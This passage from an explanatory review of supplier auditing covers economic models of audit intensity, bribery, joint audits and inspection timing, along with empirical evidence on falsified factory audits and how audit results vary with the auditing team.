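| Care | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Hiding effort | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Buyer's profit | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Supplier's profit | 1.50 | 1.78 |

The supplier does almost no hiding in either column, so the backfiring condition does not hold. The supplier takes less care because the fine compensates the buyer for part of the harm, which gives the buyer less reason to look for unsafe factories. The buyer's chance of buying from an unsafe factory rises from 25% to 45%. The supplier is better off with the fine than without it, because it faces a much weaker audit and spends less on care.

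The result depends on who receives the money. If the supplier paid the same fine to the state, the buyer would still bear the full harm and would audit nearly as much as before, with an effort of about 0.60, and the supplier's care would rise to 0.39. In the model, raising the supplier's own loss from harm always increases care and reduces hiding, as long as the money does not go to the buyer. A company that uses contract penalties to recover its losses from a scandal should therefore expect its own audit department to become less vigilant.

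Canceling orders when hiding is detected can fail for another reason. In a second example, the supplier hides heavily, with an effort of 0.927, and its care is 0.100. The buyer then threatens to cancel the order if it catches the supplier hiding. The chance of catching it is one tenth of the supplier's hiding effort. Hiding falls to 0.712 and the buyer's audit effort rises from 0.041 to 0.163, but care falls to 0.095 and the buyer's profit falls from 0.502 to 0.431.

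The supplier takes less care because safety is now worth less to it, not because audits are weaker or hiding has increased. It would bear some of the cost of an accident only if the order went ahead, and it now loses 7% of its orders for hiding, whether or not the factory is safe. The buyer also loses some profitable orders from safe factories. Levi's reduces this problem by helping suppliers that report their own failures.

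A fine that rises with the amount of hiding and leaves the order in place works better. In the example with an audit effort of 0.8, charging the supplier 0.2 for each unit of hiding effort doubles care to 0.095. A buyer can't observe hiding effort directly, so it would have to base the fine on what its auditors uncover.

The working paper also warns that making deception harder can backfire. This is compatible with the Newswise summary's advice to make hiding more costly, because the effect depends on which cost rises. A supplier decides how much to hide based on the cost of hiding a little more. If tougher record checks push it to buy software that produces a complete second set of books, its total spending on deception rises, but each further false record costs almost nothing, so it may hide more.

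Hiding can also discourage the buyer from auditing, because an audit that finds little is hardly worth its fee. Zhang, Aydin and Parker (2019), in *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, study a buyer that must either pay to fix a supplier that fails its audit or drop it. Dropping a supplier weakens competition among those that remain and raises the buyer's costs. They find that the buyer may stop auditing altogether and tolerate some violations, and that it is likely to tolerate more when audits are inaccurate.

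### What the result depends on

Nobody seems to have measured the cost curve that determines whether auditing backfires. Plambeck and Taylor suggest that the backfiring condition is common or becoming more so, but their evidence is anecdotal. They also offer a simpler test, which is whether the supplier is likely to hide its violations successfully. This test works for the quadratic curve and others in which perfect hiding has a finite cost, but it fails if the cost of removing the last traces of a violation rises without limit.

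Suppose instead that every extra $1,000 spent on hiding halves the remaining detection probability. Once the supplier has started to hide, it responds to a tougher audit by spending just enough more to cancel the effect, so care stays the same however hard the buyer audits. If the curve relating hiding expenditure to detection probability is slightly steeper, more auditing always increases care, and if it is slightly flatter, more auditing always reduces it. The model therefore shows buyers that tougher audits can reduce care, but it can't predict whether they will, because the curve hasn't been measured.

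Some forms of concealment probably do have increasing returns, which is the dangerous case. If an auditor interviews 42 workers and any one of them could reveal that children work in the factory, coaching the first few achieves little, but coaching the last one removes all the remaining risk. Coaching each worker is worth more than coaching the one before, so a supplier that starts has good reason to finish. Physical defects are different, because a supplier can't pay to hide something like a missing staircase from an auditor who looks for it.

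This difference is a problem for a model that reduces safety to a single probability. Real audits cover many items, and a tougher audit might lead the same supplier to build the staircase but falsify the overtime records. Plambeck and Taylor show that their results hold when a factory can be unsafe in several ways that harm the buyer to different degrees. But the supplier still makes one decision about care and one about hiding, so the model cannot represent a supplier that improves on one item while cheating on another.

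The supplier also plays the game only once. In a longer relationship, the staircase and the accounting software last for years, and whichever the supplier buys first makes its later choices cheaper. The buyer may also learn from former employees or from accidents that an earlier pass was false. Wang and colleagues study a supplier that can evade audits over time, but their answer relies on rewarding self-reports, which this model does not include.

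One of the model's extensions fits known cases well. Even if a buyer pays to make the supplier's own factory safe, the supplier may send part of the order to an unauthorised subcontractor. Plambeck and Taylor find similar results in this situation, except that the supplier now works to hide the subcontractor's workshop, as happened when Jiutai's dog costumes were taken to Ease Clever for Walmart's inspection.

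### Bribed auditors

A supplier can also pay the auditor. In *Responsible Sourcing under Supplier-Auditor Collusion*, Chen, Yao and Zhu study a buyer that sets a quality standard and hires an auditor to check it. Suppliers differ in quality, which they cannot change and only they know. When both the supplier and the auditor are corrupt, a supplier below the standard can bribe the auditor to pass it. The penalty the supplier risks grows with its shortfall.

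Suppose an order is worth 2 to the buyer, costs a supplier of perfect quality 1 to produce, and can cost the buyer up to 5 if quality is poor. If nobody takes bribes, the buyer pays 1 and sets the standard at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the supplier and the auditor are corrupt, and that the expected penalty for a bribe is 2 times the supplier's shortfall from the standard. At a standard of 0.80, corrupt suppliers with quality as low as 0.60 gain from bribing the auditor. Raising the standard to 0.85 keeps out every supplier below 0.70, because their larger shortfall makes the expected penalty outweigh the gain from a bribe.

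The stricter standard raises the buyer's expected profit from 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 without bribes. It hurts honest suppliers, because when the auditor is honest, the buyer turns away a quarter of the suppliers it would have accepted under the old standard. If the expected penalty for bribery is low enough, raising the standard no longer helps, and the buyer either keeps the original standard and tolerates the bribes or stops buying.

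Heavier penalties for bribery can at first lead to more of it. In this example, raising the expected penalty from 1.05 to 1.2 times the shortfall increases the chance of a bribed pass from 4.5% to 5%. As with the fine for harm, the problem arises because the buyer becomes less strict. Here it feels safe enough to relax its standard from 0.99 to 0.95. At 2 times the shortfall, the chance of a bribed pass drops to 3%. The buyer's profit rises with the penalty throughout.

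A buyer can avoid the risk of bribery by sending its own staff to do the audit, if they are honest. With the figures above, it is worth paying up to about 0.05 more per order for this, or 5% of what the buyer would earn on a perfect supplier. *Responsible Sourcing Under Supplier-Auditor Collusion* uses this trade-off to explain why many global brands use in-house audits. However, the model does not include care or hiding effort, so it cannot show whether suppliers would spend the bribe money on better concealment if the auditor could not be bribed.

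### Audits that several buyers share

When a factory supplies many brands, each brand pays for its own audit, and losing one customer may not hurt the factory much. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) compares three arrangements for two buyers with a common supplier. In the independent arrangement, each buyer audits and punishes alone. In the joint arrangement, the buyers split the cost of one audit, and both reject the supplier if it fails. In the shared arrangement, they audit separately but exchange reports, and both reject the supplier if it fails either audit.

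The joint audit always produces the most compliance. Because the buyers split the cost, they choose a more thorough audit than either would pay for alone. Both buyers earn more than with independent audits, and the supplier earns less. *Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains* (Chen, Qi and Dawande, 2019) adds that firms acting separately may neglect a supplier whose audit would benefit them most as a group, and that joint auditing corrects this.

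Exchanging audit reports is less reliable because each buyer audits less, hoping to learn from the other's audit. If audits are cheap and the supplier gains little from compliance, compliance can be lower than with independent audits. *Supplier Audit Information Sharing and Responsible Sourcing* likewise finds that sharing audit results can make manufacturers' sourcing either more or less responsible.

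Caro and colleagues leave out hiding, so their results do not show whether joint audits avoid the backfiring condition. Hiding is easy to add to their model. In one of their examples, the supplier receives 900 from each buyer and loses a further 1,000 for each buyer that rejects it. Full compliance costs the supplier 1,500, and harm costs each buyer 1,000. Suppose the most thorough audit costs 50 and the cost of hiding rises with the square of hiding effort.

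| | Compliance with independent audits | Compliance with a joint audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier cannot hide | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Perfect hiding costs 2,500 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Perfect hiding costs 1,250 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The joint audit keeps its advantage if hiding is expensive, but it makes the factory slightly worse if perfect hiding costs less than full compliance. In that case, the buyers raise their audit effort from 0.40 to 0.56, and the supplier responds by raising its hiding effort from 0.44 to 0.62. Joint audits can therefore bring about the backfiring condition because they make audits more thorough, which is also why they work when suppliers can't hide.

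The best-known joint programmes began in Bangladesh in 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. European retailers led the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which 166 clothing companies signed and was meant to cover 1,800 factories. North American retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Accord legally bound its members to stop buying from factories that refused to remove hazards, while the Alliance did not. Caro and colleagues' model predicts that factories comply more under the Accord for this reason, and that its members earn lower profits because their liability is greater.

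The Accord also had two advantages that the model does not capture. It focused on fire and building safety, where a supplier has trouble hiding a weak column or a missing exit, and its members committed money to repairs, which lowers the cost of care but not the cost of concealment. A joint audit of working hours or wages would have neither advantage, and the threat of losing every customer at once would give the supplier a strong reason to falsify its records more carefully.

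## Models of when to inspect: fixed schedules, random timing and self-reports

A buyer that knows how many audits it can afford must still decide when to make them. Surprise audits give suppliers less chance to prepare, but some models favour a fixed schedule, and others favour quiet periods followed by random visits. The best timing depends on what the buyer wants from an audit, how long the evidence of a violation lasts, and whether suppliers have reason to believe the buyer's promises.

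The models describe a schedule by its inspection hazard, the chance that an inspection comes in the next short period, given the time since the last one. Under a fixed schedule, the hazard is zero until the date arrives. Under purely random timing, it is constant, so a supplier audited yesterday is as likely to be audited tomorrow as one last audited years ago. The timing of unannounced audits can be anywhere between fixed and purely random. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, point out that inspections usually come without notice but often follow a predictable schedule.

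### Random timing sustains effort more cheaply

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm whose quality changes at random between high and low. Effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when outsiders believe its quality is high, and each inspection publicly reveals its quality. There are no fines. The inspector commits in advance to the best schedule that makes full effort worthwhile for the firm at every moment.

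Effort today helps the firm only if the improvement lasts until the next inspection. A distant inspection matters less to the firm because it discounts later income (at rate r) and because quality may change before the inspection (at rate λ). An inspection t time units away has a weight of e^(−(r+λ)t) in the firm's decision. The firm makes full effort as long as the expected weight of the next inspection is at least q = k(r+λ)/λ, where k is the cost of effort.

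With r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, q is 0.22. Under a fixed schedule, the weight is lowest just after an inspection, so keeping it from falling below 0.22 requires inspections at most 1.38 time units apart. Just before the next inspection, the weight is close to 1, more than four times what the inspector needs. Random inspections at a constant rate of 0.31 keep the weight at exactly 0.22 all the time and occur once every 3.2 units on average, which is less than half as often as under the fixed schedule.

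Surprise matters most for conditions that can change quickly. In Myanmar, for example, masks and soap appeared in factories when auditors were due. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment with fish vendors, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable monitoring as under any other regime.

### An inspector who wants information may prefer a schedule

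A buyer may also want to know a supplier's condition to make decisions, such as where to place next year's orders. The buyer learns almost nothing from auditing again the next day, but a new audit becomes more useful as the last result goes out of date. Varas and colleagues show that if the inspector did not also need to motivate the supplier's effort, it should wait a fixed time and then inspect.

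When both effort and information matter, the best schedule can combine fixed and random timing. The inspector leaves each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection. When that period ends, it inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate. With the numbers above, after a quiet period of 0.5 time units it must inspect 21% of firms immediately, because the quiet period has weakened their incentives. The share rises to 57% after 1 unit and to 100% after 1.38 units, when the schedule becomes fixed.

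Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because an inspector who checks often to gather information already checks often enough to sustain effort. The case for random timing is stronger when inspections are expensive and when effort is costly. The time after an inspection during which no other takes place can also depend on the last result. In the UK, inspectors have visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five, which makes sense in this model if information about poor schools is more valuable.

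Kim's 2015 model of environmental inspections compares only two schedules, a periodic one and a random one with a constant hazard. The inspector can commit to either and wants firms to disclose their violations. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) report in *Relational enforcement* that Kim found random inspections to be better if fines are high enough to make firms disclose, and periodic inspections to be better otherwise.

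A simple calculation suggests why low fines favour a fixed schedule. If nobody discloses violations, the inspector has to find them itself. An inspector that visits every twelve months takes six months on average to find a violation that began on a random day. If it visits at random times, but still once a year on average, it takes a full year, because random timing leaves some very long gaps. A buyer that expects no honest reports, and whose suppliers cannot hide anything, would therefore find violations sooner with regular visits.

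### Evidence that lasts makes surprise less valuable

In the model of Varas and colleagues, an inspection reveals only the firm's current quality, so a firm can neglect its work and recover before the next inspection. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, assume instead that neglect leaves permanent evidence. The inspector commits to a schedule and wants the firm to exert continuous effort at the lowest inspection cost. If the inspector finds any evidence of neglect, it ends the relationship with the firm.

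If evidence lasts, a supplier has no safe period after an audit, because the next audit will still reveal what it did. Fixed and random schedules then cost the same, provided that effort does not change how long the relationship lasts. Ball and Knoepfle conclude that the advantage of surprise in earlier models came from those models' assumptions about what an inspection can detect.

Timing matters again when effort changes how long the relationship lasts. Suppose neglect can cause a breakdown, such as a fire, that puts the supplier out of business. A distant audit hardly deters a negligent supplier, which may not survive until then. But the buyer still has to budget for that audit, because it expects its suppliers to be careful and survive. It therefore gets more deterrence for its money by spreading the possible dates so that some fall early. It cannot just choose between auditing at once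 and auditing years later, because a supplier that escaped the early audit would know it was safe until the later date. The buyer can avoid this problem by keeping the chance of an imminent audit the same for as long as none has happened, which is called a constant hazard.

By contrast, a fixed inspection date is best when effort brings a breakthrough that ends the project, as in a start-up. If the date is far enough away, honest entrepreneurs often finish before it, which saves the inspector the cost of inspecting them, while negligent ones are still there to be inspected.

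In the table's example, each inspection costs 1 and the discount rate is 1. Without inspections, neglect would be worth 2 to the supplier and effort would be worth 1. Breakdowns and breakthroughs, where they occur, arrive at a rate of 1.

| What effort does | Total inspection cost, fixed schedule | Total inspection cost, random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a breakdown | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Does not change how long the relationship lasts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
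| Brings a breakthrough | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Most of what supplier audits check, such as wiring and fire exits, belongs in the first row. But Ball and Knoepfle also consider neglect that leaves evidence only gradually. In that case, two inspections in quick succession are wasteful, because the second is unlikely to find anything new. If neglect raises the risk of a breakdown only slightly, a fixed schedule is best. If it raises the risk a lot, the best schedule starts with a period without inspections, followed by a chance of an immediate inspection and then random inspection at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues found the same pattern, for a different reason.

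Permanent evidence is a strong assumption for supplier audits, because a manager who unlocks a fire door before the auditor comes leaves no trace that it was locked. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) lets the employer choose the monitoring technology as well as its timing, and again finds that the best monitoring happens at random times. An employer who wants persistent effort should look for rare but informative bad news and dismiss the worker as soon as it appears.

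### A rising charge for self-reports can replace surprise

A self-report is a supplier's disclosure of a violation before an inspector finds it. Suppose a violation would cost a supplier 10 if an audit found it, but the buyer charges only 5 for a self-report. If the supplier knows the next audit is on 1 December, it will wait until 30 November to report, because it prefers to pay later, and the violation will go on doing harm until then.

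The buyer could remove the reason to wait by making the audit date random. It could also raise the charge over time, at the same rate as the supplier discounts the future, so that paying later is no cheaper than paying now. Wang, Sun and de Véricourt analysed the second approach in 2016, for an inspector who wants prompt disclosure and can commit to both the audits and the charges. According to a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, the best policy in that case combines a fixed audit schedule with a subsidy for self-reports that shrinks between audits. The inspector needs to audit only when the charge has reached the maximum penalty. After a clean audit, the charge drops and the cycle starts again.

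### Inspectors who cannot commit

All of these inspectors can commit to a schedule. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle 2021; published in 2024 under the names Achim and Knoepfle) models an inspector that can skip an inspection whenever it likes. The inspector wants the supplier to make full effort and report every breach. Once the supplier achieves compliance, it lasts for a while. The inspector can impose fines up to a limit.

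The inspector does best by inspecting on dates that the supplier can predict. If the inspector misses a date, the supplier notices at once, concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort, so the inspector keeps to the schedule. If the dates were random, the supplier could not tell whether an inspection had been skipped or none had been due, and the inspector would be tempted to put each one off.

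An inspector could still randomise between an early and a late date if it expected the same cost from both. But it could then always choose the early date at no extra cost, even though the supplier would know when to expect the inspection. Randomising therefore doesn't reduce the inspector's expected cost.

The inspector also uses self-reports. While the supplier reports compliance, it pays nothing and faces inspections at regular intervals. If it reports a breach, it pays a lump sum, which is smaller the earlier in the cycle it reports, and then a running fine until it fixes the problem. The inspector does not inspect during this period because it already knows about the breach.

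This lack of commitment can force the inspector to inspect much more often. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, effort costs 1 per time unit and the largest possible penalty is 20. Shocks to compliance arrive once per time unit on average, and a supplier that makes full effort is compliant after 80% of them. Without commitment, the inspector has to inspect after every 1.2 time units of unbroken compliance. If it could commit to random inspections, one every 4.5 time units on average would be enough.

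Achim and Knoepfle show that as compliance becomes less persistent, the cost of predictable inspections grows without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. A supplier that expects to return to compliance before a known inspection date has little to fear from it, so the inspector has to inspect more and more often. A buyer that cannot commit might therefore be able to enforce the upkeep of a building with annual audits, but not the daily use of masks.

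| Model | What the inspector wants | Can it commit? | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (2015) | Disclosure, or compliance where fines are too low for disclosure | Yes | Random for disclosure, fixed otherwise |
| Wang, Sun and de Véricourt (2016) | Prompt disclosure | Yes, including the subsidy | Fixed |
| Varas and colleagues | Effort and information | Yes | Random for effort, fixed for information, sometimes mixed for both |
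| Ball and Knoepfle | Continuous effort | Yes | Random to prevent breakdowns, fixed to encourage breakthroughs |
| Achim and Knoepfle | Effort and disclosure | No | Fixed |

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspections credible. The first is to have one body decide when to inspect and another bear the expense. In German banking supervision, for example, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. Outsourcing the whole task would not help, because the contractor would face the same temptation to skip inspections. The second is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, publishes about 100 to 300 inspection reports a year. When it announced in 2020 that it would select more audits at random, Wagner and Knoepfle warned that this could undermine its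 oversight in the long run if the PCAOB also weakened reporting standards.

### When the supplier can pay to defeat the audit

The supplier cannot pay to hide a violation in any of these timing models. Wang and colleagues add this option to the model with self-reports. A problem arises at the supplier at random, with rate λ, and only the supplier knows about it. It harms the buyer continuously until someone pays r to repair it. An audit costs the buyer k and leads to a penalty of up to F if it finds the problem.

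The supplier can pay h once to reduce the detection probability from 1 to β. It can also report the problem, repair it quietly at its own expense, or do nothing and hope that no audit comes. The buyer commits in advance to the audits, the penalty and the charge for a self-report. If the supplier reports, it pays only the charge, and the buyer covers the rest of the repair cost.

No policy is better for the buyer than one that leads the supplier to report every problem immediately. Suppose that under some other policy the supplier would delay reporting a problem or hide it, at an expected cost to itself of 4. The buyer could instead charge 4 for an immediate self-report. The supplier would be no worse off, and the buyer would avoid any later audits and the harm from the delay. The maximum penalty serves only as a threat, since no supplier ever has to pay it.

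As in Malik's model, too high a charge would lead the supplier to hide the problem. If evasion is perfect (β = 0), the charge can therefore never exceed h, the cost of evasion. In the paper's main example, F = 10, k = 2, λ = 0.2, h = 5 and the discount rate θ is 1. Each cycle begins with a quiet period of about 1.25 time units, in which the buyer makes no audits. During this period, the charge for a self-report rises from about 1.44 to 5, just fast enough that the supplier gains nothing by waiting.

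Once the charge reaches 5, it can rise no further, and the buyer needs audits to stop the supplier from waiting. Over a short time dt, waiting saves the supplier θh × dt in discounting. If the buyer audits at rate m, the supplier also has a probability m × dt of paying 10 instead of 5. The two balance when m = θh/(F − h), which is 5/5 = 1 in this example. The buyer therefore audits at a constant rate of 1, and the average wait for an audit after the quiet period is 1 unit of time. A certain audit at the end of the quiet period would expose the supplier to a loss of 10, which is more than is needed to deter waiting. After a clean audit, the charge returns to 1.44.

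The table shows how the policy changes with the cost of perfect evasion, if a repair costs 12.

| Cost of evasion | Quiet period | Charge for a self-report | Audit rate afterwards | Average time between audits | Buyer's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.71 to 2 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.44 to 5 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.78 to 8 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.70 |
| Evasion impossible | 1.69 | 1.84 to 10 | Certain audit | 1.7 | 1.69 |

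When evasion is cheap, the buyer has to keep the charge low. A supplier gains less by putting off a small payment, so the buyer audits less often. Even so, the buyer's total cost is higher because it pays for more of each repair. If it did no audits and paid for every repair itself, its expected cost would be 2.00, so the scheme saves it 12% when evasion costs 5. The supplier's expected payments are about twice what the audits cost.

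The timing depends heavily on how impatient the supplier is. A discount rate of 1 means that a payment one time unit away counts for only 37% of its value, which is extreme if the unit is a year. At 10% a year, with the other numbers unchanged, the quiet period lasts 1.6 years and the charge rises only from 4.27 to 5. The buyer then has about a 10% chance of auditing per year. Such rare audits are enough because a patient supplier gains little by waiting, but a supplier that is short of cash, or expects to lose the buyer's orders soon, would need more frequent audits.

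### Why audits matter even if the supplier could defeat them

Audits are useful even when the supplier can make every one of them fail. A supplier that expected no audits would leave the problem alone and pay nothing, rather than spend 5 to hide it. The buyer needs audits to make doing nothing risky, and it needs the limit on the charge to make reporting no more expensive than hiding.

In this model every audit therefore finds nothing, because any supplier with a problem has already reported it. In a real programme, a clean audit record could mean that suppliers report their problems or that they hide them well. The number of self-reports would help distinguish the two. If problems arise at each supplier at a rate of 0.2 per time unit, a buyer with 100 suppliers should receive about 18 reports in the first time unit, and a buyer that receives none should be suspicious.

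The result holds only if the supplier has not yet paid for its means of evasion. If it already owns software that produces a second set of books, h is close to zero, so the charge must also be close to zero and the buyer pays for nearly the whole repair.

### When the fixed schedule returns

Evasion is often imperfect, so an audit may find a problem the supplier has tried to hide. Wang and colleagues show that a fixed audit cycle is best when, and only when, the repair costs at least as much as the largest penalty the supplier can bear and evasion is so expensive that the buyer can ignore it.

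The more effective evasion is, the more it must cost the supplier. With F = 10 and a repair cost of 12, evasion must cost at least 4.5 if audits still find half of the hidden problems, and at least 7.1 if they find only a quarter. Above these levels, the supplier prefers reporting to hiding even when the charge reaches 10, so the buyer can return to the schedule in the last row of the table, with an audit every 1.69 time units.

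A supplier that can afford the repair can also avoid the charge by fixing the problem without reporting it. If the repair costs 7, a supplier facing a charge of 8 would do this. The harm would end, but the buyer, unaware of the repair, would keep paying for audits. The charge therefore stops rising at 7, and from then on the buyer audits at random, at a rate of 7/3.

The hardest case is when evasion is cheap but does not always work. Wang and colleagues could not solve it in general, so they considered only policies in which the charge stays proportional to what the supplier would expect to lose if it tried to hide. The best of these policies always includes random audits.

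In this case, as evasion becomes less effective, the buyer first audits more often and then less often. With an evasion cost of 2 and a repair cost of 10, the average time between audits is about 5.0 units if audits never find hidden problems. It falls to 2.0 if they find half of them and to 1.5 if they find 70%. From about 77% upwards, the fixed schedule applies and the time rises to 1.7. At first, better detection makes audits more useful compared with discounts, so the buyer raises the charge and audits more. Later, each audit is such a strong threat that the buyer needs fewer of them. The number of audits is therefore a poor measure of how well suppliers can hide problems. The buyer's total cost, however, falls steadily as detection improves.

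### If the buyer cannot keep or fund its promises

Under this policy, the buyer must keep two promises that it will be tempted to break. The first is to keep auditing even when the audits find nothing. If suppliers believe that the audits have stopped, they will neither report their problems nor bother to hide them. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing Maschler's roulette wheel with the decimals of a published stock index, which would decide each day whether to audit, but suppliers would still have to notice if an audit was due and no auditor came.

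The second promise is to accept the reduced charge. Once a supplier has admitted a problem, the buyer could demand more money or cancel the contract, and a supplier that expects this will hide the problem instead. Breaking the promise even once could lead many other suppliers to hide problems too. The EPA has published its rules for reducing penalties for firms that disclose violations, which makes such a promise harder to break.

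A buyer also needs enough money to make the payments it promises. If a repair costs 12 and perfect evasion costs 5, the buyer must pay at least 7 towards every repair, and more during the quiet period. With 100 suppliers, it would pay about 170 in the first time unit, before its first audit. If it offered only half the cost of each repair, the supplier's share would be 6, and every supplier with a problem would pay 5 to hide it. Audits would then find no problems even though the factories had not been repaired, and more frequent audits would not help.

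The discount may also weaken prevention. In this model, problems arise at the same rate however careful the supplier is, so a promise to pay most of the repair bill cannot make it careless. But a real factory might spend less on maintaining its wiring if the buyer will pay for most of the damage. Wang and colleagues leave this question for later work. Until someone answers it, a buyer would be safer offering the discount only for problems that a careful supplier could not have prevented.

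A discount also can't reveal problems that the supplier doesn't know about. Wang and colleagues extend their result to such suppliers only for the case where the penalty on unknown problems equals the cost of the audit and the repair minus the harm an undetected problem would do. Their model can more easily include discovery by outsiders, such as journalists or campaign groups. This works like a free random audit that the supplier cannot evade, so the buyer can raise the charge for a self-report without driving the supplier to hide problems.

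A buyer that cannot commit to random audits could fall back on Achim and Knoepfle's predictable schedule, under which suppliers notice if the buyer skips an audit. But their model does not include hiding, and a supplier that knows the audit date can have its double books ready in time.

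## Audit records and worker testimony

The models don't show how often suppliers deceive auditors in practice. The largest body of evidence is in the files of auditing firms, a few of which have let researchers study thousands of their reports. Workers and auditors have also described what happened behind the scenes at some audits, and their accounts help explain what the files leave out.

### How often auditors receive false information

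The largest set of records comes from a global auditing firm that Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, calls "AUDCO". His team spent two years persuading companies to share data and signed non-disclosure agreements in return. According to a summary in The Conversation, the team examined 40,458 audits covering seven years and found that about 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, where 31,652 of the audits took place, so it was at most about 27% across the other eleven countries. *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* (Bennett, Jarratt and Cribb, 2021) gives a figure of 41% for clothing factories alone.

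The 45% counts audits based on unreliable information from factories, which is a broader category than proven fraud. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports in *Audits aimed at flagging labor abuses are designed to fail, investigation finds* that almost a third of the audits were falsified. If both figures count the same audits, more than one in ten used information that was unreliable for some other reason, perhaps only bad record-keeping. But an audit could count as unreliable only if somebody noticed a problem, so the other 55% would include audits of any supplier whose false time sheets matched its production logs and what its coached workers said.

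The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with local wage laws than the reliable ones. A buyer that ranked its suppliers by reported hours would therefore tend to reward those that lied. Kuruvilla used only the reliable audits to study wages. In 14,315 of them, from ten countries, wages rose every year and were nearly always above the legal minimum, but far below the living wage that many codes of conduct require. Even these findings may be too favourable, because leaving out the unreliable audits removes many of the worst employers if factories that underpay their workers are also more likely to falsify their payrolls.

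Some suppliers hire consultants to help them deceive auditors. Kuruvilla found consultants in China who write scripts for workers, falsify records and have their own staff pose as factory managers during the audit. ICIJ reports that some promised a "100%" pass rate. Their prices might help researchers estimate the cost curve for hiding violations, which determines whether more auditing backfires. Consultants can also use what they learn about auditors at one factory to help another, so hiding violations probably gets cheaper as more buyers rely on the same checks.

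### How much depends on the audit team

The number of violations recorded at the same factory depends on who does the audit. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large firm conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory, which rules out lasting differences in size or industry as explanations, and the firm said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability.

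| Difference between audits | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team is all female, not all male | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, not all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The audit is unannounced | 0.2 more (not statistically significant) |

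Each effect is small, but together they could hide real change or be mistaken for it. Suppose a buyer pays for an audit by a team of men and women who have never seen the factory. The next year, the supplier pays, and the team is all male and includes one man from the first audit. If the effects multiply, as the statistical model assumes, the number of recorded violations falls by 17% even though nothing at the factory has changed.

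A higher count does not necessarily mean a more accurate audit, since a strict auditor may record trivial problems or make mistakes. But the training result is hard to explain that way, because the courses teach skills such as detecting payroll manipulation. The firm's auditors also told Short and colleagues that factory workers tend to be women and their managers men, and that the workers speak more openly to women. A graduate degree made no measurable difference. Experience raised the count at first, but the gain faded after eight or nine years with the firm. The effect of who pays is the least certain, because buyers chose the payer, although the firm said they did not base the choice on a factory's violation rate. A randomised experiment on auditors' pay tests this more directly.

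Buyers can also choose between their own auditors and an outside firm. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) used a global clothing brand's records and found that the brand's employees recorded more violations than outside auditors did. This fits the bribery model of Chen, Yao and Zhu, in which in-house audits protect the buyer, but outside firms may instead be less thorough where the client can't see how hard they are working. Outside auditors recorded more violations when the brand's own staff also audited some factories in the same market, and when a different firm had made the previous visit. A separate study of audits against management standards found that remote audits recorded fewer violations than in-person visits.

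### Announced and unannounced audits

Most supplier audits come with advance notice, which critics argue lets suppliers hide violations. Short and colleagues found that unannounced audits recorded only 0.2 more violations than announced ones at the same factory, a difference that could have been due to chance.

One explanation is that much deception doesn't require advance notice of an audit. A factory that keeps double books all year can show an auditor the false set on any day. Suppliers may also be able to predict unannounced audits from the intervals between past ones. And because the result is an average over many kinds of violation, it could hide a large effect on those that are quick to fix, such as a blocked exit.

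However, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) found that recorded violations fell by 23% after an announced audit and by 19% after an unannounced one. The paper compared 8,677 audits from the same period, 76% of them announced, with each factory's previous audit. Audits by better-trained auditors were followed by larger improvements only when the supplier had received notice. Hugill and colleagues regard notice as a sign of trust, which makes suppliers more willing to learn from the auditor and to comply in return.

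This interpretation is open to doubt because buyers decided whether to announce an audit, and those that did may already have had better relations with their suppliers. The difference is about 0.3 violations per factory, and it weakened when the researchers excluded audits that followed the previous one unusually soon or unusually late. A supplier that had weeks to prepare for one audit may also have learned to hide more at the next, which would look like improvement in the records. However, if factories clean up before an announced audit, they start from a lower count and have less room to improve, which could bias the comparison in the other direction.

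Hugill and colleagues accept a trade-off, and that a buyer trying to catch serious violations may need a different policy from one trying to help a supplier improve. But they overstate the evidence when they say Short and colleagues showed that announced audits find fewer violations, because that result was not statistically significant.

Suppliers can learn much more than the date before an audit. The Outlaw Ocean Project's *Only financial transactions we cannot easily fabricate* transcribes a conversation recorded at an Indian shrimp company. One speaker expects to get all the details of an audit three to four weeks in advance, and describes the work as "managing that show, and managing the records". If the remark in the title is right, auditors might learn more by comparing payrolls with bank transfers than by asking for more of the company's own documents.

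### What a falling count can mean

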